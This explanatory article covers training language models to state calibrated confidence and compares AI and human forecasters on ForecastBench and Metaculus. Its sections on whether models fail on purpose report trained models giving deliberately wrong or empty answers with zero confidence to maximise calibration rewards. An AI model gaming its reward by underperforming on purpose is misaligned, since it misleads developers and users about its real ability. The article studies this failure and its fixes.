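With the logarithmic score, no bonus for correctness is large enough to guarantee that the likelier answer earns a higher expected reward, because a right answer given with zero confidence has an infinite penalty. If the bonus is 1, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues restore the guarantee by multiplying the logarithmic penalty by about 0.19 and keeping the stated confidence above 1 in 203. Damani and colleagues show more generally that a large enough bonus always exists if the proper score is bounded.

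### Do models learn to fail on purpose?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on four question sets. When they rewarded only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse in a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer the questions. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were all 0.00, which gave it the best Brier score and ECE in their study.

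A reward with a point for correctness and too heavy a penalty produced a subtler failure. One of the four collections was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied texts. Tan and colleagues removed two of the texts at random, which made some questions much harder. The table gives the share of right answers after training:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
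|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier term made the model lose about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This is roughly what the algebra predicts, since giving up is the better strategy only when the chance of success is low. A developer who looked only at the average might mistake the drop for a general loss of ability.

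The incentive does not always have this effect. On BigMath, a collection of math problems, the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems where the model was right only 32% of the time. On another collection, DeepMath-103K, it wiped out accuracy at every level of difficulty. Damani and colleagues also found mixed results with the logarithmic score. In an artificial task, where the model saw a few random draws and had to guess the next, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA it kept answering and got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Neither group can yet predict when the failure will appear, so it is safer to use a reward that doesn't create this incentive.

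A reward can meet all of Tan and colleagues' conditions and still train a model badly. One such reward, their hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, produced a model with 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The theorem identifies the behavior with the highest expected reward, but training may not produce that behavior.

### Results on questions with known answers

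Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, either with RLCR or on correctness alone. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that the model would often have to answer without enough information. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with correctness alone, but the ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 without it. The model trained on correctness alone gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%.

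RLCR also improved discrimination. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training on correctness alone gave 0.50, the same as chance, so the stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. RLCR gave 0.69, which is useful but far from perfect.

The researchers then tested both models on six other collections, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The ECE averaged 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with training on correctness alone. The original model had averaged 0.40, so training on correctness alone had made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse. An error of 0.21 is still large. The RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question, even though only one could be right.

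The model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the six datasets, because its stated confidence was 85% to 100% on all six and it happened to get about 90% of the CommonsenseQA questions right.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward rather than its instructions, which tell the model to discuss its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained on correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE rose to only 0.09.

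A stronger alternative is a second model that reads the first one's answer and estimates whether it is right. Damani and colleagues trained such a classifier, which had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. In mathematics, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than plain RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Its confidence estimates generalized less well to other subjects, and it requires running two large models.

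Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, prevent deliberate errors in a different way. Their model answers first, and the training procedure then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, with a logarithmic score. Since the reward never applies to the choice of answer, it gives the model no reason to choose a bad one. They trained Llama-3-8B on questions from TriviaQA. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, while the ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. In some training runs, however, the model ended up giving the same confidence for every answer.

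A small classifier that read the model's internal activations did about as well as the trained model on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.82. The model evidently already had information about which answers were doubtful, and the reward taught it to state it. The classifier was much less reliable on medical exam questions, with an ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.11 for the trained model.

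Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. Just before a model writes a confidence from 0% to 100%, it assigns a probability *q*ᵢ to each of the 101 possible numbers *i*. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score that each number would earn and averages them with those probabilities. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected result is

*p*(1 − *p*) + Σ *q*ᵢ(*i*/100 − *p*)²

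This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole percentage nearest to *p*, which is 67% if *p* is two-thirds. The developer can calculate exactly how each *q*ᵢ should change, whereas reinforcement learning involves trying different confidences and seeing how each is rewarded. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors.

The next table compares each model's ECE before and after training. "Other questions" come from collections the model did not train on, and their figures are averages unless the table names a single collection.

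| Method and model | Trained on | Same kind of question | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | BigMath | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | MedQA: 0.45 → 0.11; CommonsenseQA: 0.28 → 0.29 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
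| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

The methods consistently do worse on the second kind of test than on the first, though the rows can't be used to rank them because the test collections and instructions differ. A model that has learned its error rate on HotpotQA has only partly learned its error rate in general. ConfTuner's weak result with Qwen2.5-7B also shows that a model trained with a strictly proper objective can still be badly overconfident.

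Training on one subject can also damage answers in another. Damani and colleagues gave one version of their math model example analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning. It had the best calibration of the versions they tested, but its accuracy outside mathematics was only 43.8%, versus 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for it. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

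### Events that happen only once

The outcome of an event is only a noisy sign of whether a model's forecast was good, whereas an answer key shows whether its answer to a trivia question was right. Each forecasting question has a single outcome, so training has to average out the noise over many questions.

A detail of the training algorithm can spoil this. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the model answers the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Training then makes the answers with positive results more likely.

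Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model forecasts 0.6 once and 0.8 once. Both forecasts are off by 0.1, so they have the same expected Brier reward. If the event happens, the 0.8 forecast earns 0.06 more than the average of the two rewards, and if it doesn't, it earns 0.14 less. Over many such events these differences cancel, since 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0. But the standard deviation of the two rewards is also 0.06 when the event happens and 0.14 when it doesn't, so dividing by it turns the differences into +1 and −1. The 0.8 forecast then comes out ahead by an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

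The same happens with any other pair of forecasts, so training keeps pushing the model's forecasts towards certainty. The division reduces the score to a count of wins, which gives the model the same reason to exaggerate as a forecaster in a contest with a single prize.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this fault using a logarithmic reward and larger groups. They first trained a minimal model to learn how often the answer was "yes" in each of 20 categories of artificial question. With GRPO, it learned to forecast 1% for every category with a frequency below one half and 99% for every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict, for real gene-editing experiments, whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a given trait of the cell. The ECE was 0.29 with ordinary GRPO and 0.04 once they removed the division by the standard deviation.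 Two other algorithms, which never divide by it, also gave 0.04.

The yes-or-no calls were 67% or 68% accurate in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Damani and colleagues also removed the division from their training, as did Tan and colleagues.

### Training on real outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The model was given a question and news headlines from before a certain date, and it output a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

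With ordinary GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" twenty times at a press event, although in its reasoning this was only extremely unlikely. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%, but the model began to mix English with Chinese and write gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and chose ReMax, an algorithm that also omits this division. They trained the final version on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones.

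The results on 1,265 later questions were as follows (lower is better in both columns):

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The comparison with o1, a leading model of the time, is less clear because the trained model's score came from averaging seven forecasts, which usually helps, and the table's other model forecasts are not described as averages. A version trained without averaging scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

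Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question. The trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39. A forecaster can profit against a more accurate market if it has some information that the price doesn't reflect. The simulation assumes, though, that the model could always buy at one cent above the last quoted price.

### Replacing outcomes with past frequencies

Single outcomes can be a very noisy training signal. Suppose a football team has a 70% chance of winning, and a model must learn to forecast 0.7 rather than 0.8. If the team wins, a forecast of 0.8 gets a better Brier score than 0.7 by 0.05. If it loses, 0.8 scores worse by 0.15. On average, 0.7 scores better by only 0.01, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per game. It would take more than 300 independent games for the expected advantage to be twice the standard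 error.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to give win probabilities during American football games. Rewarding the model according to who won failed, and the noisy signal also corrupted its written reasoning. They replaced the outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. If that share is 70%, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.01 worse than a forecast of 0.7, whoever won the game. They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by applying the training only to the final number.

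With direct forecasts, Singh and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without special training. But its Brier score was no better than the general-purpose model's or that of a simple table of past results. One would expect this, because a model rewarded for matching past win rates earns the most reward by reproducing them. It cannot account for a quarterback's injury if the description of the position omits it. The market kept a small lead, which the researchers attribute to live information from the game.

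A training target based on past win rates rests on facts about the world, but it also depends on which situations someone chose to count as similar. Football provides thousands of comparable positions, whereas nobody could compile a table of past rates for whether a particular government will fall this year.

### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so most of this training uses questions that have already been resolved. The model must then forecast without using the outcome. A proper score rewards the best prediction from whatever the model has seen, so a model that has seen the result scores best by predicting it with near certainty. Such a model learns to look for clues that reveal the outcome instead of weighing evidence. When it later forecasts an unresolved event, it may mistake an ordinary remark for such a clue and be far too confident. If the test questions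 also leak their outcomes, an excellent score will hide this overconfidence.

The outcome of a question can leak into a model's training text if the event happened before developers collected that text. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence and rewards it with 1 minus the Brier score, uses only questions that came out after the underlying model's release. Search tools can also leak the outcome, because a page with an early date may contain later additions. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find headlines that leaked information about the outcome, and dropped the affected questions from their test. They checked only the test set, so some leaks may have remained in the training data, but these would probably have made the model do worse on the test.

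The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a developer collects only settled questions in March, and one asks whether a minister will resign before the end of the year. That question would be settled by March only if the minister had already resigned. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed when they collected them.

Repeating the training questions causes a related problem. A model that has learned who won an election will do very well on a question about the campaign. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question once, in date order, because a second pass led it to learn "the future".

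Questions that a language model writes from news articles need particular care, since the article contains the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs the model to state an opening date for each question at least a few days before the article appeared, and to leave out of the background everything that happened after that date and anything that hints at the answer. The model may not always follow these instructions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) shows the forecaster only text from before the cutoff and uses a different system to look up what happened.

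Asking about events that have not happened yet removes most of these routes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on a continuous stream of such questions, but each reward has to wait until the event's outcome is known.

### How far the results reach

The best-supported finding is that training with a reward or loss based on a proper score can greatly improve a model's stated confidence on questions like those it trained on. Separate research groups have found this in several families of models. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt achieved it with little or no loss of accuracy on those questions. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence usually improves but often remains far from accurate. For real-world events, Turtel and colleagues' gain over the original model is statistically solid, but it comes from one model and one market.

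Nearly all these models are small, with about two to 14 billion parameters, and the benefit varies even among them. When Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B with RLCR, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after training on correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. *FutureWorld* describes one experiment with a much larger model, in which researchers trained 120 billion parameters using a Brier reward and about 10,000 past questions, and reports notable gains on a benchmark from the forecasting site Metaculus.

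Damani and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to learn to answer wrongly on purpose when the reward is for calibration alone. Larger models also tend to be used on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and errors in checking distort the confidence the model learns to state. In their math experiments, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because mistakes by the automatic checker could make training unstable.

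A small trained model can sometimes estimate confidence in a larger model's answers better than the larger model can. Li and colleagues used a ConfTuner version of Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the confidence of answers by GPT-4o, a much stronger model that they could not retrain. The ECE averaged 0.10 across five question sets, compared with 0.16 when GPT-4o judged its own answers. Most of the improvement came from HotpotQA and from TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. On the other three sets, the two models' estimates were about equally well calibrated.

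## Are AI forecasters as accurate as the best people?

The model that Turtel and colleagues trained on real outcomes forecast less accurately than the market. Developers have since built much stronger systems, usually by giving leading language models search tools and combining their forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a leading test of such systems, announced that several had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A company that sells superforecasters' predictions objected to the announcement eight days later.

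Both sides accept the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. They disagree about whether the people were tested fairly and whether the systems made their own forecasts, and no scoring rule can settle either question.

### How ForecastBench works

FRI's test, ForecastBench, asks only about things nobody knows yet, so a system can't have picked up the answers in training. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the last 30 days of the next three months than its recent 30-day average. The other half, the "market questions", come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan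 would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The two halves count equally. A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier scores are based on too few outcomes to be reliable.

The benchmark's human baseline comes from a single round in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters in that round. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so comparing raw Brier scores would favour whichever group had the easier set.

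For market questions, FRI corrects for this by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 90% and the event happens, the market scores 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, or 0.03 after the adjustment. If the price is 50% and the event happens, the market scores 0.25. A forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16, or −0.09 after the adjustment. A negative result means her forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was. As long as she can't move the price, the subtraction doesn't change which forecast gives her the best expected score, so the adjusted score is still strictly proper.

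Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores, treating each score as the sum of a question's difficulty and a forecaster's skill. Suppose people average 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old model averages 0.15. On the 2026 questions, the old model averages 0.20 and a new one 0.12. The new model is 0.08 better than the old one, which was 0.05 worse than the people, so the method puts the new model 0.03 ahead of people who never answered the same questions. This overstates the new model's skill if the old model has become worse because its knowledge is out of date. According to Dominus, FRI therefore drops models from the estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

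### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI began to publish its results on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √average Brier score) × 100%

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100% and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is always on the correct side of 50%, but scores 51%.

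The change doesn't affect the rankings, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would be a serious mistake, because the square root of a single squared error is the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. It could also change the rankings. A forecaster who misses by 0.4 on each of two questions has a better average Brier score than one who misses by 0 and 0.7, but a worse average absolute error.

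FRI first stated that the index was strictly proper, but Kučinskas and colleagues added a correction on 5 March after two readers pointed out the error. Even when the square root is taken last, forecasters can raise their expected index by exaggerating slightly, because the expected square root of a score differs from the square root of the expected score. With ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes", a forecaster maximizes the expected index by reporting about 72% on each. The exaggeration is roughly inversely proportional to the number of questions, so it hardly matters over several hundred.

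The scale does affect how progress looks. Lowering a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds one point to the index, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4 points. FRI drew a straight line through past results to predict when AI would match the superforecasters. Switching to the index moved the predicted date from March to May 2027, even with the same underlying forecasts.

Figures from different dates are not comparable either. FRI subtracts the market's error on each question, then adds back the market's average error over the whole pool. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had stayed at −0.0173. The market made larger errors on the newer questions, which raised the average that FRI adds back.

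### Likely parity

The July announcement appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

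FRI tested whether the leading systems differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. That result gives no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal, because a test with too few questions can also give a high p-value when one forecaster is better.

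The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had dropped below the superforecasters by mid-April. In July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to a few lucky outcomes.

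Good Judgment, the company that objected to the parity claim, has an obvious commercial interest in the answer. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI compared improving AI systems with a fixed sample of people who had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and the company cites experiments in which teams outperformed individuals. Its April article adds that about eight people answered each ForecastBench question, while even a basic client job involves at least 16.

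This limits what it means for a system to match the 2024 result, which records what a group of skilled people did under time pressure. A better organised group might well have beaten it. The age of the sample is a separate problem. On market questions, FRI measures both people and systems by how far they improve on the market of their day, so the comparison is fair only if the markets of 2026 are as hard to beat as those of 2024 were. It understates the systems' ability if traders now use AI and prices have become more accurate, and overstates it if the newer questions come from neglected markets.

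### Did anyone beat the market?

Good Judgment also complained that FRI's July article ignored the copying of market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants in its main competition the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

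A proper score can't distinguish a forecaster who reaches 36% after a week of research from one who copies 36% from a website, because both get the same score whatever happens. Subtracting the market's score doesn't separate them either, since the same amount is subtracted from both. It does make zero a useful baseline, because a forecaster who improves on the market will have a negative adjusted score on average.

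Dominus used this zero in August 2026 to reanalyse 423,396 resolved market forecasts. For each of 527 entries, the analysis repeatedly drew random samples from the questions it had answered, to see how much its average adjusted score depended on which questions it happened to get. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two results stood out:

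| | Average advantage over the market (Brier score) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they were given, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price would have lost by about 0.008 and could have counted among the 442. FRI told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems with tools, since they can look it up. The choice doesn't change the result for most entries. Of 273 on the published leaderboard, 239 did no better than the newer price, and 204 did no better than the older one.

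The treatment of the two winners is more doubtful. Dominus exempts both from the correction because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI recruited before anyone knew how they would do. But FRI singled out Cassi's system because of its position on the same leaderboard, so its p-value should still be corrected somewhat for its hundreds of rivals. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had predicted that, with enough attempts, some system would pass the human mark by chance. By Dominus' own arithmetic, about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of them would have seemed to beat it even if none had any real advantage.

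These figures also show that the market questions establish little about whether Cassi is as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's advantage over them is 0.0047. If the two intervals in the table are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from Cassi being about 0.029 better to about 0.020 worse. Both of those differences are larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market, which was 0.017.

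For ordinary models without search tools, the evidence is clearer. FRI tested its own selection of models with and without the market price in their instructions. Without the price, their median index on market questions was 51.5, barely better than saying 50% every time. With it, the median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tests whether forecasters' probabilities add information to the market price. It measures how much the logarithmic score improves when a forecaster's probability is added to a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone. Over 25 rounds, general-purpose models improved the score by about 0.001, with no upward trend. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, though this comes from a single round with 56 market questions.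 Specialised systems with research tools did slightly better than the general-purpose models, but Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, calls that signal fragile.

If a user only wants an accurate probability, it doesn't matter whether the system copied it from a good market. But the same system may be useless on a question that no market covers, and the user can't tell this from its score on market questions.

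Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system was as accurate as the market but, according to its own output, relied heavily on market trackers. The test covered few outcomes, because it went back only to November 2024 and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight such decisions a year. As an example of human judgement, Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters' Brier score was better by slightly more than 0.01 on that one event.

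Trading profits are another sign that a forecaster knows something the market price doesn't reflect. An article in the Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and that a rival firm, FutureSearch, gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. The first result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case among a great many traders. The second covers only about three months, and the article doesn't report how much risk the firm took.

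### The Metaculus contests

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning AI. Hundreds of people and systems entered, but the people were not necessarily among the world's best. First place also depends partly on luck, and a contest with prizes for the leaders can reward extreme forecasts. A forecaster who works with Preseen had already written in the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that such results were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

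Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of selected professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. This removes the need to adjust for difficulty. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
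| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points are differences in logarithmic score multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals would lead by 20 points if they gave the actual outcome a 61% chance and the bots gave it 50%.

Metaculus published the spring result in September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Good Judgment can therefore no longer cite a large lead for the professionals in every contest, as it could in July. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935. Working back from that figure gives a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6 points, which rules out a lead as large as the one in 2025 but not a moderate lead for either side.

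The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. In a ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

### How many questions would settle it?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one really has a Brier score 0.01 better than the other. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about

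*n* = (2.8 × *s*/0.01)²

independent questions, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a single question. Dominus' interval for the superforecasters, based on 57 resolved questions, implies that *s* is about 0.065 when the opponent is the market. That gives about 330 questions. With only 57, the smallest difference a tester could detect this reliably is 0.024.

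If the forecasters answer different sets of questions and the tester compares each forecaster with the market, the tester needs twice as many questions, about 660 from each. With no adjustment, the number is much higher. A forecaster who says 90% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. To detect a difference of 0.01 between two such forecasters' average scores, the tester would need about 9,000 questions from each.

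All these figures assume that outcomes are independent, but they often aren't. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives the example of infection rates in several countries, which may rise or fall together because of shared factors. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs 3.7 times as many questions, or about 1,200 instead of 330. The paper proposes giving related questions less weight. The problem is acute for ForecastBench's dataset questions, because each can ask for up to eight forecasts of the same statistic at different dates.

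FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet. If current systems answer the same questions, researchers will no longer need to extrapolate from 2024. The round may still be too small to detect a difference of 0.01. In the 2024 round, people were given 90 market questions, only 57 of which had resolved two years later.

Waiting for outcomes also favours short-term questions, because a forecast about next month can be scored long before one about 2030. Many of the questions that do resolve were nearly settled when the forecasters saw them. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Competent forecasters will usually get almost the same score on such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats AI as equal to top humans on ordinary questions but still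 regards conditional and long-range forecasts as open problems.

Forecasts can be scored before a question resolves by comparing them with the crowd's current opinion. A ForecastBench (2025) team presentation describes doing this for market questions until they resolved. A forecaster can get a perfect interim score this way by copying the crowd, and unless the question is about the crowd itself, the score doesn't check the forecast against outside facts. The scores in Dominus' reanalysis use only resolved questions.

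Testing systems on past events is faster still, and it can supply thousands of outcomes at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka and colleagues, warns that the answers can leak into such tests through the model's training data or the choice of questions, as they can in training. A search tool limited to old pages may also give hints if the search engine ranks those pages partly by what readers found important later. Even a small leak can spoil a close comparison. If a system's Brier score would be 0.10 without leaks and it finds the answer to one question in ten, its average will improve by about 0.01.

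## How can an open-ended answer be scored?

A trivia test or a forecasting contest fixes its questions in advance. A language model asked for a biography produces a paragraph, which no scoring rule can grade as it stands. There is no short list of possible outcomes like "rain" and "no rain", and many wordings state the same fact. The model's output also determines which claims there are to score, and it can omit uncertain ones.

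### Why not score the words?

Developers already use the logarithmic score in pretraining to score a model's predictions of text. The Brier score would require the probability of every text the writer might have written, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this problem by applying the Brier score to one token at a time. A model that gives the right probability at every step also gives the right probability to the whole text, so the rule remains strictly proper. When they trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the logarithmic score worked best and the Brier score worst, but they report gains from fine-tuning models with the Brier score.

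The token-by-token Brier score, like the logarithmic score, rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their errors. A developer who wants accuracy therefore needs labels that depend on the facts.

### Splitting an answer into claims

In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues proposed scoring an answer by labelling its atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model splits the answer into these claims, and a checker compares each with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of claims that the source supports, averaged over the tested model's answers. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) follows the same basic steps but searches the web for evidence.

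An example comes from Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, who print a model's biography of Rory Byrne, a South African designer of Formula One cars. In shortened form, the model believes that Byrne is a British engineer and is 75% confident that he was a chief designer for Ferrari and McLaren. "Believes" is not a number, so Band and colleagues have another model translate such phrases, guided by the probabilities that people attached to them in an earlier study. If it translates "believes" as 80%, the result is as follows:

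| Atomic claim | Label | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne is an engineer | true | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Byrne is British | false | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Byrne was a chief designer for Ferrari | true | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Byrne was a chief designer for McLaren | false | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Two of the four claims are true, so the FActScore is 50%. The average Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by assigning each claim a probability of 50%.

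Both figures depend on how the model splits the answer. If it keeps Ferrari and McLaren together as one false claim, the FActScore falls to 33% and the Brier score worsens to 0.41. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns of this effect. It also warns that a splitter can alter a claim so that it is true but no longer represents the original.

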